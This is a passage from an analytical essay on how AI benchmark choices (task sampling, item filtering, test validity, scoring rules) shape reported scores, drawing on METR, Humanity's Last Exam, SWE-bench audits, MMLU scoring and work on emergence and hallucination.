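| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

The models rank in the same order in both columns, but the gaps between them differ. GPT-5's horizon was about 16 times that of the later GPT-4 on the old tasks and about 59 times on the new ones. The uncertainty is large, and the old interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it attributes to updating its pool "without having a rigid selection criteria".

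That admission matters because the time horizon depends on how tasks are sampled. Nguyen and Fithian's mathematical definition assumes that someone draws tasks from a distribution, *D*. Without *D*, the chance of success on "a two-hour task" has no definite value, because two-hour tasks vary in difficulty and nothing sets the mix of easy and hard ones. METR never drew its tasks from a stated *D*. It calculates its margins of error by resampling the tasks it has, which shows how much the estimate might change with another batch of the same sort, but a batch of a different sort could change it more.

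Benchmark designers also have to decide which tasks count as separate, much as archaeologists have to decide whether to lump similar finds into one type or split them into several. METR groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine variations on making a crossword together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

METR has tried other sets of tasks, with mixed results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source software, the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models of the same period. Kwa and colleagues suspect this is partly because SWE-bench's annotators underestimated how long the easiest issues take outsiders. Kwa and colleagues also rated METR's longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment. The models did worse on the messier tasks but improved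 at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones.

METR's comparison across domains likewise found similar exponential trends with very different horizons. Some of those estimates are rather indirect, because METR assumed that β was 0.6 for benchmarks with only a published overall score, too. *BRIDGE* (2026) criticises this work for relying on rules of thumb for each benchmark and strong assumptions about how tasks are structured.

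The systems have since become too capable for the 2026 suite as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, says she doesn't take the specific number literally. METR had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In May, METR began to warn that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

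METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

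The update also includes tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that its staff didn't consider a single one useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who thinks of research ability mainly as coding will be impressed by these results, and someone who thinks of it mainly as knowing what to work on will be much less so. (One set of results can't show whether judgement is improving more slowly, only that it is behind.)

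Days later, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were less secure, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis is good evidence that the trend doesn't depend on exactly how long people took, but it can't show that the trend would hold with a different choice of tasks.

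Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it wouldn't. He compares horizons that people have extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google about work inside those companies. At 80 percent success, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He is comparing extrapolations with data that other people collected on other tasks, so METR's choice of tasks may not explain the whole gap. But a gap in this direction is what one would expect, because METR had warned that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

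### Choosing by occupation

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) starts from the American economy rather than from the skills that make up an ability. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to GDP, and most of the work activities that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists for those occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own representative work. The public portion has 220 tasks, an average of five per occupation.

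This largely gets around the missing list, because government statisticians had already sorted work into sectors, occupations and activities, without language models in mind. OpenAI therefore didn't have to decide whether an accountant's task counts as reasoning.

The borrowed list reflects a particular view of what matters. GDP leaves out most unpaid work, so it includes a travel agent's work planning Mira's ferry trip but not the same work done unpaid by her father. Work outside the nine sectors is missing, and so are many occupations. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks covering 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The median task takes an expert 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, and comes with six reference files, compared with one for GDPval.

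It isn't yet clear how much the omissions matter. *Joules-to-GDP* reports results for only the original 220 tasks, and the added tasks aren't a GDP-weighted sample either. So there is a reasonable alternative to OpenAI's choice, but the paper doesn't measure how much it would change the scores.

The professionals also had to decide which parts of their work were representative. GDPval's graders compare a finished product, such as a document, with an expert's. That format probably can't test whether someone notices that a client is about to leave, which an experienced account manager might consider her most important work of the week.

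### Claiming only what is on the list

A benchmark team can reply that it only specified a set of tasks, took a sample and reported how the model did, and never claimed to measure reasoning, engineering or the economy. Bean and colleagues accept something like this for GSM8K, which they call generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school maths questions. They ask for more clarity only where people extend the result from maths problems to logical reasoning.

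This is a good reply, because the team no longer has to hold that a single ability underlies the answers, or that tasks that are hard for people are hard for machines. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) comes close to this kind of claim. Epoch AI, the research group that published the test, gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's general capabilities index, met the standard it sets for employees, and this result is useful to Epoch even without a theory of intelligence.

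But the team still has to decide which tasks to include and how to weight them. Suppose the ferry company's help desk logged the 10,000 messages it received last year, of which 7,000 were about timetables, 2,000 were about refunds and 1,000 came from stranded passengers. A model answers 90 percent of the timetable messages correctly, 60 percent of the refund messages and 30 percent of those from stranded passengers. If every message counts the same, it scores 78 percent.

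With a complete log, the company doesn't even have to sort the messages into kinds. It can draw 200 at random, and the sample will contain each kind in roughly the same proportion as the log, so Hodder's problem with the pits and hearths doesn't arise. But if the company leaves out messages from stranded passengers because a program can't mark the replies, the score rises to 83 percent. If it gives each kind of message equal weight, because helping a stranded passenger matters more than answering a question about the 7:10, the score falls to 60 percent.

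These choices depend on what the company wants from a help desk, not on whether the model reasons, so the reply succeeds against the charge that choosing tasks always presupposes a theory of the capability. But the choice still isn't neutral, and it limits what the score can be used for. A rival company whose passengers are stranded far more often can't use the 78 percent as it stands. If the first company publishes its results for each kind of message, the rival can reweight them to match its own proportions, provided the test included messages from stranded passengers.

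## What does keeping or dropping an item assume?

A benchmark team usually writes more items than it keeps. It may drop an item because the item is too easy, because it is faulty, or because models' results on it don't fit their results on the rest of the test. An easy question can still be a good one, and so can a question on which strong models do worse than weak ones, though teams tend to think of dropping items for any of these reasons as quality control.

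### Dropping what models can already do

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, about two-fifths of them in mathematics. Two American organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built it after leading models began to score above 90 percent on older tests. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes how they built it. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, each with an answer and a worked solution. Several leading models tried every question first, and a question went to a reviewer only if the models failed it or, when it was multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing.

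The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions were too hard for the models. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

In the first results, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1 percent and o1 8.0 percent. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that these low scores were partly by design, since the organisers had tried to remove questions that existing models could answer.

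Keeping only the questions that one model missed can give very different scores to two models that did equally well on the full set. Suppose models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate questions, including 450 that both solve. Then A alone solves 150, B alone solves 150, and neither solves the other 250. If the team keeps only the 400 questions that A missed, A scores zero and B scores 150 out of 400, or 37.5 percent. Filtering with B instead would reverse the scores. Removing every question that either model solved would leave 250 questions, and both models would score zero.

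The real filter was less exact, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. A model that gets a question right one time in ten will usually fail it during filtering but may get it right later. The organisers give this as a reason the scores weren't zero, and they warn readers not to read much into small changes near zero.

But the filter can't be the whole explanation for the low scores. Claude 4 Sonnet came out after the exam, so nobody could have used it to choose the questions, yet it scored only 7.8 percent. Newer models have done much better. GPT-5 reached 25.3 percent, and in *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured Gemini 3 Pro at 40.4 percent on the questions without images. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers' earlier account, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) had thought models might pass 50 percent by the end of 2025.

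Filtering out easy questions makes sense if people will use the benchmark to compare later models. But it makes the low scores weaker evidence for another claim in the *Nature* paper, that there is a marked gap between models and human experts, because the organisers had already thrown out the questions that models could answer. An excavator who recorded only the pits without pottery couldn't use the record to show that the settlement had little pottery. Measuring the gap would require choosing questions without looking at how the models did on them, and giving the same questions to experts.

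Readers can't easily correct for the filter either. Only 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts produced a question that stumped the models, but several attempts could belong to one question, because the organisers encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. The counts therefore don't show that the models could answer 81 percent of the questions.

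### How the filter collects wrong answers

A filter that keeps the questions models get wrong will also keep questions whose official answer is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate questions have a wrong official answer. Models answer 80 percent of the other 950 correctly and never match a wrong official answer. The filter removes 760 sound questions, leaving 190 sound questions and all 50 flawed ones. Filtering alone has raised the share of flawed questions from 5 percent to 21 percent.

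Expert review can miss these errors. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy in full. According to the article, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI research agents, compared the exam's chemistry and biology answers with published research and judged about 29 percent of them incorrect or misleading. The organisers ran their own check and got about 18 percent, or 25 percent when they used a procedure closer to FutureHouse's. So the error rate depends partly on how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong.

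Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Some of the revisions affect only the worked solution, which doesn't count towards a model's score. On the revised exam, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40.4 to 48.2 percent and GPT-5.2 from 33.4 to 43.3 percent. The seven models in their table kept the same order, apart from one tie that the revision broke. But on just the questions with a changed problem or answer, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

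Some of this rise may come from how the revisers looked for errors. They had several models attempt each question eight times and treated extreme disagreement with the official answer as a warning sign. Searching hardest where models disagree with the official answer will mostly turn up corrections that favour the models. Human experts made the final decisions, which is a safeguard, but they could only correct errors that someone had noticed.

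Whether an answer key is wrong can be a matter of interpretation, as one correction shows. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that the main model accepts or rejects. Test takers had to say how often the main model would accept if the two were the same model. The original key put the rate below 100 percent because graphics chips may do the arithmetic slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100 percent because the algorithm implies it, and said that the original had confused theory with hardware.

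That is probably right if the question was meant to test theory, but an engineer who runs these systems might well prefer the original answer. The revisers' rule was to preserve what each question was meant to test, so they first had to decide what this one was meant to test.

The questions that nobody could settle aren't spread evenly across subjects. Among the questions that failed the first review, the reviewers could nearly always say whether a maths answer was right or wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they marked roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers as uncertain. A team that drops every question it can't verify will therefore end up with a larger share of maths questions, even if nobody on the team thinks maths matters more.

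### Tests that reject good code

The best-documented case of faulty items comes from software. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request that the project's developers have already dealt with. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, or change to the code. The patch must then pass all of the tests in two sets, which the model never sees. One set checks that the patch resolves the issue, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

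The developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not every fix someone else might write. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says that some tests rejected correct patches, and that many issues were too vague for a model to know which solution the tests required. In 2024 OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

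Epoch AI has since left out 16 of the 500 problems because they don't run reliably on its computers, for instance when a test needs network access. Nobody needs a view about programming ability to see that a test won't run. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* calculates that leaving out these problems would only move GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9 percent to 59.8.

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9 percent and rising only slowly. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the problems. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent).

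- In 49 problems (35.5 percent of the 138), the tests were too narrow. They insisted on some detail of the original fix and so rejected other fixes that worked.
- In 26 problems (18.8 percent), the tests were too wide. They checked for behaviour that the problem description never mentioned.
- The other seven (5.1 percent) had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests belongs to a problem about making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. A model that solves the problem with a function of any other name fails, although the name isn't in the problem description. A wide test belongs to a problem in a mathematics library. The developers fixed three separate bugs at once and tested for all three, but the model's instructions describe only one.

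The 82 flawed problems are about 16 percent of the benchmark, enough to change what the top score means. That score, 80.9 percent, is equivalent to solving 404.5 of the 500 problems. If the top model had solved none of the 82, dropping them would raise its score to 404.5 out of 418, or 96.8 percent, leaving little room for improvement on the benchmark.

But 96.8 percent is the upper limit, and probably too high. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had considered almost impossible. If the top model had solved 31 of the 82, dropping all 82 would give it 89.4 percent. If it had solved them all, its score would fall to 77.2 percent. A model might pass an unfair test because of contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in its training data. In its reasoning on one task, GPT-5.2 mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't,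 and placed it in roughly the right version of the software.

It is sometimes unclear whether a test is unfair. Companies expect an engineer who joins a project to learn its conventions from the existing code, and a test that accepts only the conventional choice may measure that skill. The reviewer who complained that the ferry question doesn't specify that the next boat has room raised a similar issue. Few people would call that question faulty, because most count filling such gaps as part of practical reasoning.

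### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI looked only at problems that a model often failed. This is a sensible way to find tests that wrongly reject good answers, but it tends to miss tests that wrongly accept bad ones.

Suppose the program that marked the ferry benchmark rejected ten good answers and accepted ten bad ones. These errors cancel out, so the reported score of 150 out of 200 is correct by luck. An auditor who checks only the 50 failures will find the ten good answers, mark them correct and report 160, or 80 percent. The new score is less accurate than the old one, even though each correction was right, because the ten bad answers still count as passes.

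There is good evidence that SWE-bench Verified accepts wrong answers too. *UTBoost* (2025) added tests, repaired the program that read the results, and found 169 patches that had passed when they should have failed. The corrections changed 11 of the 45 places on the leaderboard. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that a patch could pass all of the developers' tests and still be incorrect. More than a third of the patches that were certainly wrong failed because the model had made an extra change.

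Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went much further in *SWE-ABS*, generating tests for relevant code that the original tests never ran. They also had a language model write patches that looked plausible but were wrong, and whenever one of these passed, they added a test to catch it. Thirty leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these patches, almost one in five. The top system's score fell from 78.8 percent to 62.2 percent, moving it from first place to fifth.

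Some of those rejections are open to dispute. In one problem, the developers wanted to change how a database password was passed to another program. The new method works only if the password is text, so their fix converts it to text first. The original test used a text password, and 25 patches passed without converting it. All 25 failed when Yu and colleagues added a test with other kinds of password, such as a whole number. They regard the conversion as a real requirement because the code can crash without it. But the issue, as they summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a critic could call the new test too broad. Whether the patches are wrong depends on how much a good engineer should anticipate without being told.

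In February 2026 OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. A day later, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* described an audit of 100 of the benchmark's problems. The writer chose them at random, so the sample included problems that models pass as well as ones they fail. Lenient tests were among the most common faults. One problem required that users be able to register without an email address, but its tests never tried this.

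OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro a few months later and reported the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software examined the 731 public tasks, along with models' attempts at them, and flagged 286 as suspicious. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks checked twice. Coding agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

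The agents had instructions to distinguish ambiguity that someone could resolve by reading nearby code from requirements that nobody could reasonably infer, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts. The engineers also found lenient tests more often, naming them as the most common problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

These figures also show that models can pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public set was 80.3 percent, or about 587 of the 731 tasks, which leaves 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the agents' count, or 105 by the engineers'. Lenient tests can account for about 30 of the 56, or 69 of the 105. The model must have passed the rest despite some other fault, perhaps because it guessed a hidden requirement or had seen the original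 fix. Dropping all the broken tasks will therefore remove passes as well as failures, and nobody can know in advance whether the score will rise or fall.

### Items that disagree with the rest

Reviewing thousands of questions by hand is slow, so some researchers use statistics to find the ones worth checking. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, start from the common habit of reporting a model's mean score as if it summed up how able the model is. They ask what would have to be true for the mean to contain everything that the results can reveal about ability. Their answer is that a single ability must underlie all the items, and that the chance of a correct answer must take this form:

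$$p = \sigma(\theta - z)$$

Here θ is the model's ability, *z* is the item's difficulty, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as in METR's formula. This assumes that a more able model has a better chance on every item, whatever the item is about, so models that get one item right should, on the whole, be more likely to get any other item right. If models that get an item right tend to do worse on the others, either the item or the assumption is faulty.

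Truong and colleagues calculate three measures of how well each item agrees with the others and send the items that agree least to an expert. One such item, from the grade-school maths benchmark GSM8K, involves finding the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 each and four ice cream bars at $0.50 each. The correct total is seven dollars, but the marking program accepted "$7" and rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models for writing the total to two decimal places, as the question does with its prices.

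The method is good at finding questions to check. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions on each of nine benchmarks, and on the benchmark where the method did best, 42 of the 50 (84 percent) had clear flaws. Earlier reviewers of GSM8K had found fault with 88 of its 997 questions, so someone checking that benchmark at random would find a bad question about once in every eleven. Bad questions can greatly affect rankings when most models score near the top. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before an earlier team revised the benchmark, and second from the top afterwards.

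The method can't find every kind of fault. If all the models fail an item because its key is wrong or because it is an impossible coding task, there is no variation in the results to compare with anything else. A sound item can also look suspicious if the stronger models share a mistaken belief that the weaker ones don't.

An odd item may also measure something else that matters. Truong and colleagues show that when models have several abilities, the items will still agree with one another if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest and no item penalises any of the abilities. An item can disagree with the others when it rewards a different ability from most of them and the models with more of that ability tend to have less of what the others reward. So whether the method flags an item depends partly on which models took the test.

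Suppose the ferry team's benchmark has 180 sums and 20 questions about whether a friend wants to leave a party. Model A gets 162 sums and 4 party questions right, scoring 83 percent. Model B gets 126 sums and 16 party questions right, scoring 71 percent. If the other models follow the same pattern, those with higher totals will do worse on the party questions, which will make these questions look faulty. Dropping them leaves A with 90 percent and B with 70, so A's lead grows from 12 points to 20. But if the team had written 180 party questions and 20 sums, the sums would have looked faulty instead. The statistics can show that the two groups of questions rank the models differently, but not which group tests practical reasoning.

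In one real case, experts rejected a question from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark. The question asked, in heavy slang, for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" (woman) working in technology. It was meant to test whether a model would produce a negative stereotype, but models that didn't know the slang wrote harmless stories about birds and scored higher for safety. The experts were right to reject the question, because ignorance of slang doesn't make a model safe. But their decision depended on what "safety" means, not just on the correlation.

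Some of the questions that reviewers faulted in ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exams, are harder to classify. Truong and colleagues object that some of its logic questions depend on Thai cultural norms and so have no single correct answer. The objection is fair if the questions are meant to measure logic, but a company that wants a model to deal with customers in Thailand might consider knowledge of those norms one of the most useful things on the test.

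Designers of human intelligence tests made the same kind of decision. When the American psychologists Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill revised the Stanford-Binet test in 1937, they tried out more tasks than they needed. They dropped a few on which boys and girls differed most, because they thought those tasks were probably unfair. They kept others with smaller differences, some favouring boys and some favouring girls, and these differences largely cancelled out in the total score.

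Terman and Merrill may well have been right that the tasks were unfair. But once they had removed them, nobody could use the near-equal totals as independent evidence that boys and girls were equally intelligent, since the designers had partly built that result into the test. Keeping the tasks wouldn't have been neutral either, because a difference in the totals would then have depended on how many tasks of each kind the designers happened to write. Either way, someone had to decide whether a difference on a particular task was a difference in intelligence or in something else, such as what boys and girls had had a chance to learn.

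### Errors that anyone can check

As defenders of benchmarks can point out, many faults have nothing to do with theories of capability, and some are hard to dispute. One ThaiExam question has a passage containing seven nouns, but the option that should read "seven" reads "three", because the software that scanned the exam confused two similar Thai numerals. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, a function has to report whether a value is absent from a list. The test gives it the number 3 and a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, then requires the answer "false", so a model that writes the function correctly fails. The project's developers later corrected their mistake, but the benchmark kept the old test.

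People can agree that 3 isn't in that list whatever they think of language models. They rely on some theory, if only about numbers and lists, but it is as well tested as the theory behind the nurse's thermometer. Correcting errors of this kind makes a score more trustworthy without committing anyone to a view of intelligence. The reply is a weaker defense of decisions about password conversions, Thai norms or a friend at a party, because people can agree on all the facts there and still disagree about whether the item belongs in the benchmark.

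Readers could allow for those disagreements if they knew which items the reviewers had objected to and why. Someone who accepts the complaint about `get_annotation`, but thinks a good engineer should have foreseen some of the other hidden requirements, could then drop the items whose complaints they accept and keep the rest. Readers can't do this for OpenAI's two audits, because OpenAI published its findings but not its label for each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

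## What does a scoring rule assume?

A scoring rule is the procedure for turning a model's answers into numbers. It is the easiest part of a benchmark to experiment on, because a team that has kept the answers can score them again with a different rule. If the answers stay the same and the score changes, the rule must have caused the change.

### Which part of the output is the answer

MMLU is a test of general knowledge, with four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. It ought to be easy to mark. But in 2023, users of a public leaderboard noticed that its top model, LLaMA-65B, had a much lower MMLU score there than in its developers' own paper. The explanation, according to Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, was that people were using different programs to mark the test. (Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, is a company that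 hosts AI models.)

A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Three programs used these probabilities in different ways.

- The original program, from the Berkeley team that created MMLU, compares only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, and treats the most probable letter as the model's answer.
- HELM, from Stanford, looks at what the model would actually write, and gives the point only if that is the correct letter.
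- The Harness, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the four full answers, each consisting of a letter and the text after it.

Suppose the correct answer is C, but the model's most probable next word is "Zygote", and C is less probable than that but more probable than the other answer letters. The original program gives the model the point, but HELM doesn't. The Harness might do either, because its result depends on the probability the model assigns to the wording of each option. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an option, so a long option tends to score lower than a short one unless the program corrects for length.

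These are the scores, in percent, for six of the eight models that Hugging Face compared.

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Under the Harness, LLaMA-65B lost about 15 points, and Falcon-40B moved from third place to first. The weakest models scored higher. Under two of the programs, GPT-NeoX-20B scored barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but its Harness score suggested that it was doing more than guessing.

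The original program's scores and HELM's never differed by more than two and a half points, though their rules give opposite results in the "Zygote" case. The scores were probably this close because each question came after five solved examples, which showed the model that it should reply with a letter. Some of the gap in the Harness result may come from wording rather than the scoring rule, because its prompts left out the line that names the subject and added the word "Choices".

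Comparing only the four letters makes sense for someone who wants to know what the model knows, not whether it can follow a format. Someone who plans to feed the model's replies into other software may care a great deal about format, and would do better with HELM's rule. Hugging Face considered choosing whichever program gave the highest average score, on the theory that it would bring out the most ability, but worried that narrowing the choice to four letters helps weaker models too much.

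You can't calculate a model's Harness score from only the letter it wrote, because the score requires the probabilities of four whole sentences. Evaluators can rescore the answers only if they saved the data that the scoring rule needs, much as archaeologists can count tiny finds later only if somebody used a fine sieve.

EleutherAI's contributors soon changed the Harness to match the original program. But a year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still reported problems that made published MMLU scores hard to compare. Hugging Face's leaderboard also had trouble with the maths benchmark GSM8K. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the marking program treated a colon as the end of an answer, which unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models. That rule was a mistake rather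 than a view of mathematical ability.

### All or nothing

Suppose a model has to copy a ten-character booking code from a passenger's email. It gets each character right with probability *p*, and a mistake on one character doesn't make a mistake on another any more likely. The chance that it gets all *L* characters right is then *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

$$P(\text{whole code right}) = p^L$$

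For a code of ten characters, this gives the following results.

| Chance of getting each character right | Average number of characters right | Chance of getting the whole code right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

From each row to the next, the number of correct characters rises by about one, but the chance of copying the whole code rises by 24 percentage points and then by more than 55. Someone who looked only at the scores for whole codes might conclude that the last model had suddenly learned to copy.

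Wei, Tay and colleagues drew attention to sudden improvements of this kind in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. This worried people who study AI safety, since a dangerous ability might also appear without warning. The following year, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some of these jumps came from the scoring rule.

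They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family by asking models of different sizes to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted only answers that were exactly right, success on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens they would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, performance improved smoothly with model size.

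They also created a jump on purpose. A family of image classifiers improved steadily with size when each image was scored separately, but seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when a model got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or a right-or-wrong mark for multiple choice.

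The size of the test also matters. If the model gets each character of the booking code right half the time, it will copy a whole code correctly about once in a thousand attempts. On a test with 200 codes, it will probably score zero, as would a model that can't read at all. Schaeffer and colleagues generated extra arithmetic questions and found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance.

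Their formula is only an approximation, as they admit, because it assumes that mistakes are independent. A model that loses its place in a code will probably get several characters wrong at once. The rescoring of GPT-3's answers is better evidence because it doesn't rely on that assumption.

There is a good defence of all-or-nothing marking. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 would be unhelpful and arbitrary. Counting wrong tokens can also be a poor measure of how bad a mistake is. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) give the example of a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724, which is wrong by only one token but by 7,000 in value. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) finds that the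 number of wrong tokens is only weakly related to whether the answer is exactly right, which is probably what people care about.

A passenger whose booking code has one wrong character can't board, so the ferry company should count only the codes that are entirely correct. An engineer predicting how well the next model will do should count correct characters instead, because that number changes more predictably. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend smoother measures for forecasting, and say that the best measure arguably depends on what people want.

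Later work suggests that the scoring rule can't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already found three tasks on which models improved suddenly under every measure they tried. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese test using right-or-wrong marks and two smoother measures based on the probabilities a model gave to the options. On all three measures, the models did better than guessing only after they could predict ordinary text well enough. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looked at models trained to add that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Even under a continuous measure, the models fell into two distinct groups.

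The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all. Schaeffer and colleagues had said they weren't ruling out real jumps. Anyone who suspects that a particular jump comes from the scoring rule can rescore the same answers with a smoother one and see whether the jump remains.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

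Under the usual rules, a model gets zero whether it invents a booking code or admits it can't read the email. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare this to an exam on which students lose nothing by guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns none, even a 1 percent chance of being right makes a guess better than "I don't know". Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, including SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine marked answers this way.

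They connect this to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible falsehoods. They asked one model for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model X gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model Y gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and says "I don't know" to the other 40. If a wrong answer costs *c* points, their scores are:

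$$X = 60 - 40c \qquad Y = 55 - 5c$$

X leads by five points if there is no penalty for errors. The scores are equal when 35*c* = 5, a penalty of one-seventh of a point per error, and Y leads at any higher penalty. With a penalty of a quarter of a point, X has 50 points and Y has 53.75. With a penalty of a full point, X has 20 and Y has 50.

A penalty of one-seventh of a point seems small. To see where it comes from, suppose X gave the same answers as Y to the 60 questions Y attempted, then guessed on the other 40, getting five right and 35 wrong. Each guess had a one-in-eight chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues show that if a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering is worthwhile only for a model that is more than *t* confident. For a penalty of one-seventh, *t* is one-eighth. Anyone who prefers X must therefore think that an answer with a 12.5 percent chance of being right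 is worth having.

A mathematician with proof-checking software can let a model try a hundred wild ideas and discard the failures, so a penalty of zero or close to it for wrong answers seems right. A wrong answer does more harm at the ferry company's help desk, because a passenger who gets the wrong departure time may miss the boat, whereas one who gets "I don't know" can ask a member of staff. Even there, a single penalty is crude, because it treats sending someone to the dock two minutes early as no better than sending them to the wrong port. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores such differences.

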